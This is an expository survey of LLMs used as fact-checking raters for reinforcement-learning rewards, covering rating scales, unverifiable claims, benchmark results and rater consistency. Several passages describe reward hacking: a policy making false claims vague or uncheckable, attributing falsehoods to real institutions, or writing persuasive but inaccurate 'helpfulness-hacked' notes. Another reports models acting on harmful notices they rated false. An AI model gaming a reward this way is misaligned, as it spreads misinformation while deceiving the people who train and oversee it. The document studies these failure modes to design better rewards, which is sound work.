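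Some evidence suggests that raters treat topics differently. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and found that accuracy varied by topic and language. The models may have had less knowledge of some topics, so this doesn't prove that they were more lenient on them. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) comes closer to showing a slant. Llama 3.1 8B responded that it was unable to write a passage supporting claims about Donald Trump, and it seemed especially sensitive about Covid-19.

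### Statements that nobody could check

Many of the statements were hard to judge without more context. Three members of the team labeled all of LIAR-New for this:

- **Possible** (927 statements): the claim is clear enough to evaluate as it stands.
- **Hard** (581): important context is missing, but an evaluation might still be possible.
- **Impossible** (449): nobody can recover the missing context, as in "The senator said the earth is flat", or there is no claim at all, as in "On taxes".

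The labels are somewhat subjective. For 342 statements, one labeler chose Possible and another chose Impossible, and the team had to review them again.

GPT-4's accuracy fell as context became scarcer:

| Statements | 0–100 score, cut at 50 | 0/1 prompt | 0.5 allowed, answered statements only | Share given 0.5 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 82.9% | 91.0% | 94.4% | 27% |
| Hard | 64.6% | 74.0% | 86.5% | 61% |
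| Impossible | 56.1% | 71.0% | 91.4% | 68% |
| All | 71.3% | 81.2% | 92.3% | 46% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 85% of the statements in LIAR-New belong to the false half. Always answering "false" would be more accurate than GPT-4 with either of the first two prompts, but its macro F1 would be only 46%, compared with GPT-4's 60.5% for the 0–100 score and 68.8% for the 0/1 prompt.

By contrast, RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model that the team had trained on LIAR's six labels, got 79.4% of the Possible statements right and 83.6% of the Impossible ones. Since the Impossible statements can't be evaluated, it had probably learned which wording tends to go with a false verdict at PolitiFact. A reward model trained on such labels could learn the same shortcut.

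Allowing GPT-4 to answer 0.5 raised macro F1 to 76.8%, partly because it skipped difficult statements. It gave 0.5 to 906 statements, including about 250 that the labelers considered Possible, but still gave verdicts on about 140 Impossible ones. On LIAR, it reached 82.2% accuracy but answered only 353 of the 1,267 test statements.

The 0–100 scale hides this uncertainty because a half-true statement could get the same score as one GPT-4 can't verify. GPT-4 gave a 50 to "A royal guard member collapsed because of the COVID-19 vaccine" and, when asked to explain the score, wrote that it couldn't verify the claim without knowing which guard this was. When the team excluded statements with scores from 49 to 51, accuracy on the rest of LIAR-New rose from 71.3% to 81.1%, which suggests that many of those scores reflected missing information.

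When a rater has to give a number to an unverifiable statement, the number doesn't measure the statement's accuracy. A reward model will learn it anyway, because the regression loss treats it like any other rating. If vague claims get 50 and plainly false ones get 20, the policy can raise its score by 30 points by making a false claim too vague to check. For example, "Antibiotics shorten colds" could become "a study found that antibiotics shorten colds", with no study named.

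More context solves part of the problem. In *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote one question about what was missing from each Hard or Impossible statement, such as the speaker, place or date, and a second copy of GPT-4 answered it from PolitiFact's article. GPT-4 then judged only 23% of these statements, up from 17%, but its macro F1 on the ones it judged rose from 71.8% to 85.4%. Even with the full article minus the verdict, it judged only 69%. A rater of chatbot answers can have much of this context from the start if it is given the user's question and the whole answer. This matters most for scoring single sentences, which often begin with "it" or "they".

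### Leave it out, give it a middle score, or label it

A developer can exclude claims that remain unverifiable, as Saju and colleagues did for their dataset using Pelrine and colleagues' definition. This keeps meaningless target scores out of a reward model's training data. But the policy can still write such claims during its own training, and the reward model will then have to score a kind of text it was not trained on.

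In the direct route, the developer can drop an unverifiable answer from its group, so that training neither encourages nor discourages it. Dropping single sentences is riskier, because the policy could fill its answers with uncheckable claims without penalty. Excluding unverifiable text can also waste a lot of data. GPT-4o, the most accurate model that Saju and colleagues tested, declined to classify 43% of the claims.

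A middle score makes more sense for an honest "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a false one scores 0 and abstaining scores m. If the policy has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, which is higher than abstaining only when p is greater than m. The value of m determines how sure the policy should be before it answers.

Experiments on factual questions with known answers fit this. *KARL* (2026) reports that with m = 0, training eliminated abstention and left the model with a high rate of false answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false one, which is equivalent to m = 0.5 and lets GRPO favor abstaining over a false answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, so m = 1. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test set and 27.5%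 in another. A policy that abstained on every question would earn the maximum reward, so the method relies on training that changes the model's behavior as little as possible.

These results concern a model that admits it doesn't know. A vague claim presented as fact is different, but if the rater gives both a 50, they earn the same reward. The rater can avoid this by returning a separate label, "unverifiable", instead of a number. The developer then chooses the reward, for instance 0.5 for an admission of ignorance and 0.2 for an uncheckable claim. This is the best of the three options for recording ratings because the developer can later turn the label into a middle score or leave the text out, whereas a 50 can't be distinguished from one that meant "half true".

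Raters may overuse a label such as "Not Enough Evidence". In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Llama 3.1 chose it for nearly half of the claims when given no outside evidence. The label may only mean that the rater lacks the information to judge the claim. If it brings a higher reward than a verdict of "false", the policy could learn to write falsehoods too obscure for the rater to recognize. A developer should test the label on claims with known verdicts before attaching a reward to it.

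### Turning six labels into numbers

Pelrine and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rate statements from LIAR, converting PolitiFact's labels to scores: 0 for Pants on Fire, 20 for False, 40 for Mostly False, 60 for Half True, 80 for Mostly True and 100 for True. Accuracy on the true/false task fell from 67.3% to 57.2%, barely better than labeling every statement true. They suspected that unverifiable statements in the training data had lowered accuracy, and thought the equal spacing might not fit the labels. They made only one attempt, with default settings, so it is unclear how much either factor contributed.

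The spacing between scores matters because training favors answers with a higher average reward. For example, a cautious strategy might always produce a Half True answer, while a bold one produces a True answer half the time and a False answer the other half.

| Spacing | False | Half True | True | Cautious average | Bold average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
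| False moved down to 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Half True moved to 50 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 60 |

All three versions rank these labels in the same order, but the first rewards the two ways of answering equally, the second rewards the cautious way more, and the third rewards the bold way more. GRPO doesn't fix this, because uneven steps between the labels' scores still change the advantages.

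There is a good case for merging Pants on Fire and False in a reward for accuracy, since a Pants on Fire claim is no less accurate than a False one. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) found that crowd workers hardly distinguished the two levels, whether they used scales of 3, 6 or 101 levels. The workers' average ratings also matched the experts' more clearly after the researchers merged neighboring levels.

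GPT-4 also struggled with the six levels. In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, a follow-up to the 2023 study, Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) divided the 0–100 scale into six equal parts. GPT-4's ratings matched the right level only 28.6% of the time. When the researchers put PolitiFact's definitions in the prompt and asked for a level directly, GPT-4 was right 26.6% of the time. They thought the six labels might be too subjective.

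### Analysis before the score

In the follow-up, GPT-4 wrote an analysis before giving each score, using a prompt from the 2023 study. In that study, the prompt had raised accuracy on LIAR from 64.9% to 68.4% with the cutoff still at 50, about the same gain as tuning the cutoff. It also increased the cost of rating the test set from about $3 to $23, because GPT-4 wrote roughly a hundred times as much text. The extra cost becomes substantial when training needs millions of ratings.

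The analyses also suggest that true/false accuracy understates the quality of the scores. A member of the 2023 team read 20 of GPT-4's explanations for wrong verdicts and found 13 reasonable. Often GPT-4 and PolitiFact both considered the statement mixed but ended up on different sides of 50. A graded reward would treat these disagreements as small errors.

Rivera and colleagues wanted to know how far to trust each score, and combined two signals. The first was stated confidence: a second prompt showed GPT-4 its own analysis and score and asked how certain it was, from 0 to 100. Most of the answers were between 70 and 90. They did carry some information, since verdicts with a confidence above 50 were right 68.6% of the time and those below 50 only 52.1%. The other signal came from sampling ten scores, a₁ to a₁₀, for the same statement and taking their average distance from 50:

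$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} |a_i - 50|$$

With both signals on the same scale, the best mix gave 90% of the weight to d and 10% to stated confidence. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.076, compared with 0.139 for sampling alone and 0.260 for stated confidence alone.

This looks like a big improvement, but d is an odd measure of certainty. Ten scores of 50 give d = 0, the lowest possible confidence, even if GPT-4 consistently rates the statement half true. Five scores of 0 and five of 100 give d = 50, the highest possible confidence, although they completely contradict each other. The combination also had a worse Brier score than sampling alone (0.334 against 0.291). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if not), so lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50%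 would score 0.25. Developers should test this measure further before using it to decide which ratings to trust as rewards.

Both studies also found large differences between two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. With the 0/1 prompt, accuracy on LIAR fell from 66.5% for the March 2023 version to 56.0% for June's. With the analysis prompt, Rivera and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 67.0% to 57.3%, and the share of replies without a usable number rose from 3% to 22%. Developers who use another company's model as a rater should therefore keep the same version for the whole training run, or the reward may change partway through.

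## LLM, crowd and expert ratings of the same claims

GPT-4 rated PolitiFact's statements from memory in 2023. Later models can draw on more knowledge and search the web, but old statements are a poor test of them because the fact-checks may be in their training data. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding new claims every quarter. Its latest set contains 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ends.

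### Models from 2026 on recent claims

Each claim has a score from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact), with 0 for "not enough information". The score depends on the claim's worst feature: a false statement, an image out of context, or an omission that leaves a wrong impression. A literally true but misleading claim therefore gets a low score.

The models rated claims on the same scale, and the researchers measured the mean squared error of the ratings. Rating a −1 claim as 1 adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, while missing by half a point adds 0.25. If every correct score were −1 or 1, a rater that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 1.

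| Model | From memory | With web search | With search, text-only claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Claude's error of 0.18 is what it would get by completely reversing one rating in every 22 and getting the rest exactly right. This is much lower than GPT-4o's error, but still above the 0.1 that the researchers consider acceptable. Putting Claude inside DEFAME, a specialized fact-checking system, raised the error to 0.28.

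Without search, many models rated claims as less accurate than they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.05 on compromised claims and 1.21 on intact ones, presumably because it mistakes unfamiliar events for invented ones. Used as a reward, such ratings would train a policy to avoid recent news even when it is true. Search reduced Gemini's error on intact claims to 0.64. Claude with search had similar errors on intact claims (0.16) and compromised ones (0.20).

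The researchers also tested the models from memory on claims going back to 2020. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims from before a model's training data ended to above 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Tests on old claims therefore overstate how well the models would rate new ones.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. From memory, Gemini 3 Flash put 81% of claims in the correct third of the scale and Claude 62%, yet Claude had the lower squared error. Claude made more small errors and fewer large ones, which suggests that it stayed closer to the middle when unsure. GRPO would largely remove the effect of this caution, because it divides by the standard deviation. If a rater shrinks all its scores to a third of their proper size, that division restores them. It matters more whether the rater gives the better of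 two answers to the same question a higher score, and neither measure tests that directly.

About half the claims are corrected versions of false ones, which LLMs wrote because fact-checkers rarely review true claims. Four LLMs read the fact-checks and converted the verdicts into scores. This conversion seems sound, since people who graded 204 of the claims gave scores very close to the LLMs' (an error of 0.034).

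### When the rater can look up the verdict

In *VeriTaS*, the search tool had to exclude anything published after the claim, so models couldn't look up the fact-check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* had no such rule. In it, DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on 6,137 claims. The models saw each claim, its speaker and definitions of PolitiFact's six ratings, and could also answer "Not enough information".

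| Setting | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard models from memory | 0.14–0.32 |
| Reasoning models from memory | 0.27–0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 |
| Most models with summaries of fact-checks | 0.80–0.92 |

Reasoning made little difference. The models it helped gained an average of 0.06 in macro F1, and one Gemini model lost 0.03. Web search helped the two GPT models a lot, but two Gemini models did slightly worse with it and almost never cited a page. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so finding PolitiFact's verdict probably accounts for much of its gain.

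The summaries made the task even easier. GPT-3.5 condensed each PolitiFact article into a paragraph, and the researchers added the verdict at the end. For each claim, a search tool retrieved the six most similar summaries, which included the right one 98% of the time. A model then had to recognize the right summary and copy its verdict. Two small Llama models still often failed, scoring 0.38 and 0.64.

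DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs mainly lack the right information, rather than the ability to reason about it. They may be right, but this experiment can't show it, because the summaries given to the models contained both the evidence and the verdict. A better test would be to give the models the same summaries without the verdicts.

When the ratings are used as a reward, the 0.9 is realistic only if the policy repeats claims that fact-checkers have already covered. A developer who mainly wants to stop a chatbot from spreading well-known myths could use a database of fact-checks this way. The database won't contain an error that the policy has just invented, so the ratings from memory or ordinary search are a better guide for such errors.

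The models should have answered "Not enough information" when the right summary was missing, but they often gave a verdict anyway. They also used that label on claims whose summary they had. A developer who gives a separate reward for unverifiable text would rely on this unreliable label.

The sources that the GPT models cited were mostly reliable, but leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues measured a website's leaning by who shared it on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). PolitiFact scores about −0.3, and the lean remained after they excluded it. The measure describes a site's audience, so it doesn't show that the ratings were slanted. They also mention that news sources' accuracy may be correlated with their leaning. Still, if these outlets neglect or misreport a topic, the rater's scores will contain the same gaps or errors.

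### What exact-label scores hide

Macro F1 counts only exact matches, so a rater that would work well as a reward can still score poorly. For example, suppose two raters score six claims, one at each PolitiFact level, numbered from 0 (True) to 5 (Pants on Fire). Rater A is always one level off. Rater B gets four claims exactly right but swaps the True and Pants on Fire claims.

| | Ratings for levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Macro F1 | Pairs in the right order |
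|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 0 | 13 of 15 |
| Rater B | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 0.67 | 6 of 15 |

Training with rater A would mostly push the policy in the right direction, while rater B would give its highest reward to the worst claim. DeVerna's team reported exact matches, so either kind of rater could have a macro F1 of 0.3. Their measure also counts an abstention as a miss, so some low scores may reflect caution rather than wrong ratings.

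One result suggests that some errors were near misses. The best combination, GPT-4o with both web search and summaries, identified 98% of the False claims but only 64% of those rated Pants on Fire. Since 15% of the claims it labeled False had other ratings, it probably labeled many Pants on Fire claims False. That confusion hardly matters for a reward based on accuracy.

Anyone testing a rater for use as a reward should therefore report squared error or ordinal alpha, and preferably also how often the rater correctly orders two answers to the same question.

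### Who supplies the right answer

All these figures treat the fact-checkers' verdict as correct. A developer who can't hire fact-checkers might use ordinary people to check the LLM's ratings. Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), a doctoral thesis updated in 2025, collects several large experiments in which crowd workers judged the truth of statements. The workers often agreed with experts. The quality of their judgments depended on their experience and on timing, and improved when researchers repeated the task over time.

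Soprano also argues that a single scale is too crude to measure truthfulness, because a statement can be imprecise, inaccurate or simply false. Workers in the thesis therefore judged each statement on seven separate dimensions, which made their judgments easier to interpret and more useful for predicting the experts' verdicts. The thesis finds that cognitive biases can distort crowd workers' judgments. Averaging reduces errors that differ from worker to worker, but not a bias that most of them share.

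Agreement also depends on the question. Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, in *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, had GPT-4o mini rate web pages about health treatments and compared the results with existing human labels. Each page got three ratings from 0 to 2:

- **Usefulness**: would the page help someone decide about the treatment?
- **Supportiveness**: does the page argue for or against the treatment?
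- **Credibility**: how correct, expert and trustworthy does it seem?

The researchers tried 32 versions of the prompt on repeated samples of 1,000 pages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With the best prompts, kappa reached 0.59 for usefulness and 0.50 for supportiveness, but it never rose above 0.04 for credibility. In an earlier study, people judging credibility had agreed with each other at a median of 0.44.

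This failure did not show up in the average error, which was 0.34 to 0.46 points for credibility, close to the 0.23 to 0.45 for supportiveness. This can happen when most pages deserve the same grade, because a rater that gives every page that grade is rarely far off. But its ratings give a policy no signal about which pages are better.

In one case, people gave a shop page selling an ankle brace a low credibility rating, while the model gave it a high score. The sales pitch apparently made people distrust the page but didn't lower the model's score. Human labels were sometimes wrong too. One assessor marked a page as not supporting the claim that cancer can be inherited, although the page listed cancer among inherited diseases.

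The good result for supportiveness suggests that a developer could build the reward by asking the LLM what a text recommends, rather than how credible it is, and comparing that with a known correct answer. The human labels for these pages work similarly, since a page is labeled most harmful if it is useful, credible and supports a treatment that doesn't work. For the antibiotics question, the LLM would only have to recognize that an answer recommends antibiotics, and the developer would use medical guidelines to determine whether that is correct. This method needs a reference answer for every question, but people can check a list of reference answers more easily than millions of ratings.

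The prompt results also confirm that context matters. Adding only the user's question to the plainest prompt raised kappa from 0.11 to 0.45 for usefulness and from 0.13 to 0.45 for supportiveness.

### Tuning a rater until people agree with it

Developers can also rewrite the rating prompt until the LLM's scores match human ratings. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *VEX-Bench* for a related task, rating how much work a piece of misinformation would create for fact-checkers. They had seven LLMs write 5,880 misleading articles. LLM raters then judged how each article looked, rather than whether it was true, scoring it from 1 to 5 for checkable claims, potential harm, signs of a credible source, resemblance to real journalism, and the effort needed to verify it.

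Two people scored 100 of the articles independently, then discussed their disagreements to produce reference scores. The team used LLM agents to tune the prompt so that GPT-5.2's scores agreed with the human ones. After tuning, alpha between GPT-5.2 and each person was at least 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, on every dimension. For source credibility it exceeded 0.8, the usual standard for reliable data. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 received the same prompt with no further tuning, and their scores agreed somewhat less with the human ones.

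Huang's team attributes the difference to calibration and expects that tuning would help the other models too. They may be right, but tuning can also make a prompt look better than it is. Suppose 50 versions of a prompt all have a true alpha of 0.60, and measuring each on 100 articles adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured alpha will average about 0.71, above the 0.667 threshold purely by luck. On new articles, that version's alpha would be around 0.60.

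The remedy is to tune the prompt on one set of articles and report agreement on another, ideally with new annotators. New annotators help because tuning can also fit the prompt to the habits of the original two. If both treat a long list of statistics as a sign of credibility, the tuned rater will too, and its high alpha will wrongly suggest that its ratings are good.

A high alpha also isn't evidence about truth unless people were asked to judge truth. Huang and colleagues used a Claude model with web search to fact-check the articles' claims. Source credibility scores were largely unrelated to the share of claims the model could support. Articles that one method had fabricated scored 80 out of 100 for source credibility, though only 10% of their claims had support. Articles from a plain request scored 52, with 40% support. The first group cited more real institutions. If a developer used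 this score as a reward, the policy could raise it by attributing false claims to real institutions such as the Federal Reserve.

Ratings with similar names can measure different things. *VEX-Bench* compared its "checkability" scores with the "verifiability" scores of an earlier judge of fake news and found only a weak correlation. Checkability measures how many specific, falsifiable claims an article makes, while verifiability measures the resources needed to check the hardest claim. A developer who borrows a rating prompt from another study should therefore check how it defines its ratings.

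### Falsehoods that nobody has checked

A policy in training constantly writes new sentences, and some of its errors will be ones that no fact-checker has seen. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs rated the credibility of recent claims from 1 to 7. The set contained 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 items of credible news, all published since September 2024.

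| Model | False claims | Credible news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.56 | 5.74 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.67 | 4.76 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.77 | 5.20 | 2.43 |

A gap of two points is a useful signal, but it has several possible explanations. The models' training data may have contained the relevant facts or the rumors themselves. The ratings may also reflect differences in style between news reports and viral claims. To test for recognition, the researchers removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians from the claims. The gaps hardly changed, which suggests that the ratings didn't depend on these cues. But a familiar rumor is often recognizable without names, and the difference in style remained.

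The study also had LLMs write new items about recent events. People reviewed 150 of them and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. Llama, Gemma and a third model rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher than the new items. Rating most of these items as fairly credible was therefore correct, and the small gap is little evidence of how models would rate new falsehoods.

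Two reviewers checked 60 of the items and agreed completely on which ones were problematic. But when they had to choose between true, unverifiable, misleading and false, kappa was only 0.15, because one often chose "true" where the other chose "unverifiable". An LLM rater can hardly match human labels on a distinction that people draw so differently.

Warnings in the prompt didn't reliably help either. Kanaan and colleagues measured how often a model rated a random genuine item above a random generated one. With Llama, several added messages, including one unrelated to misinformation, made the ratings harsher but changed this figure by less than half a percentage point. With Gemma, a simple warning raised the figure by 6 points, but warnings with examples of generated items lowered it by 7. GRPO cancels uniform harshness, so a developer should judge a new prompt by how well it separates good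 text from bad rather than by the average score.

A model may also act on text that it rates as likely false. Kanaan's team gave five models false notices, such as payment requests, and simulated tools to act on them. The models carried out 27% to 99% of the harmful requests that they had rated 3 or lower. This suggests that training on ratings could give a policy something its own behavior lacks. It also means that a policy's skill at rating misinformation is weak evidence that it won't spread any.

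The best available evidence on new falsehoods is still *VeriTaS*, where search cut the best model's error by more than half. But fact-checking one article in *VEX-Bench* cost an average of 17.9 cents, including 11.5 cents for web searches. At 17.9 cents each, the nine million ratings for one pass through data on the scale of *DeepSeekMath* would cost about $1.6 million.

In GRPO, all the answers in a group respond to the same question. Searching once per question and showing the rater the same evidence for all 64 answers would cut search costs from about $1.1 million to $16,500. It would also prevent differences in search luck from determining which answer gets the higher reward. The shared evidence could miss a false claim that appears in only one answer, so the rater would still need to run extra searches for some answers.

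### Whose judgment the reward should carry

Even with good evidence, people with different views may disagree about whether a text is misleading. If a reward model learns the average rating, its scores will mostly reflect the larger group's view. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that favors text that people with opposing views can accept.

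The idea comes from Community Notes on the social network X, where users attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits this formula to the ratings:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u\, f_n$$

Here r_un is user u's rating of note n, μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generously this user rates notes. The factors f_u and f_n capture viewpoints, and their product is high when the note suits the user's views. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint. X shows a note publicly when i_n is high enough.

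Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = 1) rate two notes, and μ + i_u is 0.4 for everyone. Leaving out the penalties that the real algorithm adds, the formula gives:

| | Left | Right | Average rating | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| Note with broad appeal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

The partisan note has the higher average because most of the raters are on the left. The other note has the higher i_n score, and would even with 95 left-leaning raters.

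In the proposal, a reward model first learns to predict how different types of users would rate a note. A program then computes the note's expected i_n from these predictions, and the policy receives that value as its reward. Because the human ratings are pointwise, the method suits a misinformation scale as well as a helpfulness scale. It also keeps each group's predicted ratings, so a developer could see whether a reward depends on one side's approval.

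Li and colleagues warn that a policy may learn "helpfulness hacking", writing polished notes that persuade all kinds of raters but are inaccurate. They also warn that it may settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and they suggest rewarding novelty to counter this. Helpfulness hacking is the more serious problem for misinformation. If people on both sides believed that antibiotics cure colds, a note repeating the claim could earn a high reward, and a correct note could earn a low one. Broad appeal is therefore better suited to choosing between accurate answers than to judging accuracy.

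LLMs now write Community Notes, which people still rate. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 27 AI accounts had enrolled by March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes using prompts and web search, without training on ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. Its notes passed X's threshold less often (13% against 18%), partly because they usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

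Parts of the proposed reward exist too. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a system in which an LLM writes several candidate notes and a second model predicts how a simulated jury of diverse raters would rate them. The system uses these predictions to evaluate finished notes, not to train the LLM that writes them.

In February 2026, X began letting experienced contributors work on notes with an AI that responds to their feedback. X's Keith Coleman called this "continuous learning from community feedback" in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). X has since presented its own AI note writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

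*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO under the proposal's name, "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its reward came from pairwise comparisons based on citations of scientific papers and was unrelated to bridging political views. There is no clear public evidence yet that anyone has trained a model on the predicted i_n score itself.

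## Rating the same answer ten times

An LLM rater may not give the same text the same score twice. LLMs normally sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so a text that gets a 6 in one run may get an 8 in the next. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often this happens. They used 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had 12 LLM raters score the answers ten times each, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. The raters saw no reference answer and wrote feedback before giving a single score for overall quality. That score covered truthfulness along with helpfulness, safety and other traits, so the results are only indirect evidence about misinformation ratings.

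Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B were the steadiest raters, with 70–80% of their scores matching their most frequent score for the same answer. For Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B, only 40–50% matched. Ten random scores on a 1–5 scale would match their own most frequent value about 38% of the time, so these two models were little more consistent than random scoring. Developers had trained both Selene and Prometheus specifically to judge answers, so such training does not guarantee steady scores.

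### Bunching and ties

The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 on the 1–10 scale, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that a model rates most answers highly when it has nothing to compare them with. Similarly, misinformation ratings would probably cluster at the low end because most chatbot answers contain few obvious falsehoods.

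Bunching produces ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. The table shows how using a ten-step scale affected the ties.

| Rater | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
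| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

When the finer scale broke ties, Llama usually scored the preferred answer higher, but InternLM did so almost exactly half the time, as it would by guessing. A finer scale helps only if the rater can tell the answers apart. The published prompt for the 1–10 scale describes ten levels but asks for a score from 1 to 5, which may have confused some raters unless it is a misprint. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, so the figures measure agreement with another LLM.

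### Reading a finer score from the rater

Girrbach and colleagues tried three ways of getting a finer score without sampling. The simplest is the expected score, the probability-weighted average that Lee and colleagues had already used as a reward. Suppose the rater gives these probabilities to two answers:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
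| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7.8 |

The most likely score is 8 for both. If the rater samples one score for each, A wins 45% of the time, B wins 13% of the time, and they tie otherwise. Comparing expected scores ranks A higher every time.

Another method asks the rater whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The last method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the rater's activations, which are the numbers an LLM computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained the probe on answers labeled good or bad and left the rater unchanged.

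They then checked how often each method gave the better of two answers a higher score. The table gives the average over ten sets of pairs, with ties between written scores broken at random.

| Rater | Written score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
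| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | – |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The expected score improved three raters and made the two Qwen3 models much worse. Prometheus failed with both prompts that asked for a single word or number, because it didn't follow that instruction.

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to poorly calibrated probabilities, but tokenization may be a simpler explanation. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a 10 starts with the token "1". If the calculation counted that token as a score of 1, an answer with probability 0.7 on a 10 and 0.3 on a 9 would have scored 3.4 instead of 9.7. The best answers would then have scored as low as some of the worst, which fits the slightly negative correlations between Qwen3 32B's expected scores and human ratings on one benchmark. A scale with only single-digit scores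 avoids this risk, whatever caused the Qwen3 result.

Using the probability of "yes" to order pairs worked fairly well, but most values were close to 0 or 1. As a result, the probability tracked graded ratings less closely than the expected score did, with average correlations for Llama of 0.53 and 0.60 respectively. A reward based on the probability would clearly separate bad answers from good ones but hardly distinguish between two good ones.

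The probe recovered a usable signal from Qwen3 14B and Prometheus, whose expected scores had failed. But it needs access to the rater's internals, and what it learns depends on its labels. When the researchers labeled answers from strong models good and answers from weak models bad, the probes ranked answers less accurately than probes trained on GPT-4's preferences. A probe for misinformation would need fact-checked examples, or it might learn to recognize the style of a strong model.

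A second test was closer to what GRPO needs. The researchers collected answers from 22 LLMs to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each method's ranking of the answers with GPT-5 mini's. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5 mini was 0.30 using written scores and 0.45 using expected scores. This is a real improvement, but 0.45 still leaves many answers in the wrong order.

All three methods give the same score every time for the same input, but only because the rater scores the answer immediately. If it writes an analysis first, the analysis can differ from run to run, and so can the expected score.

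### Switching off the randomness

A developer can also make the rater more repeatable by lowering its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a training run that kept the rater at 0.1 for this reason. If a rater at the standard temperature of 1 writes a 6 in 55% of runs and a 7 in 45%, lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes it write the 6 in 88%. The scores become steadier but lose information, because they reflect much less of the near-even split between 6 and 7.

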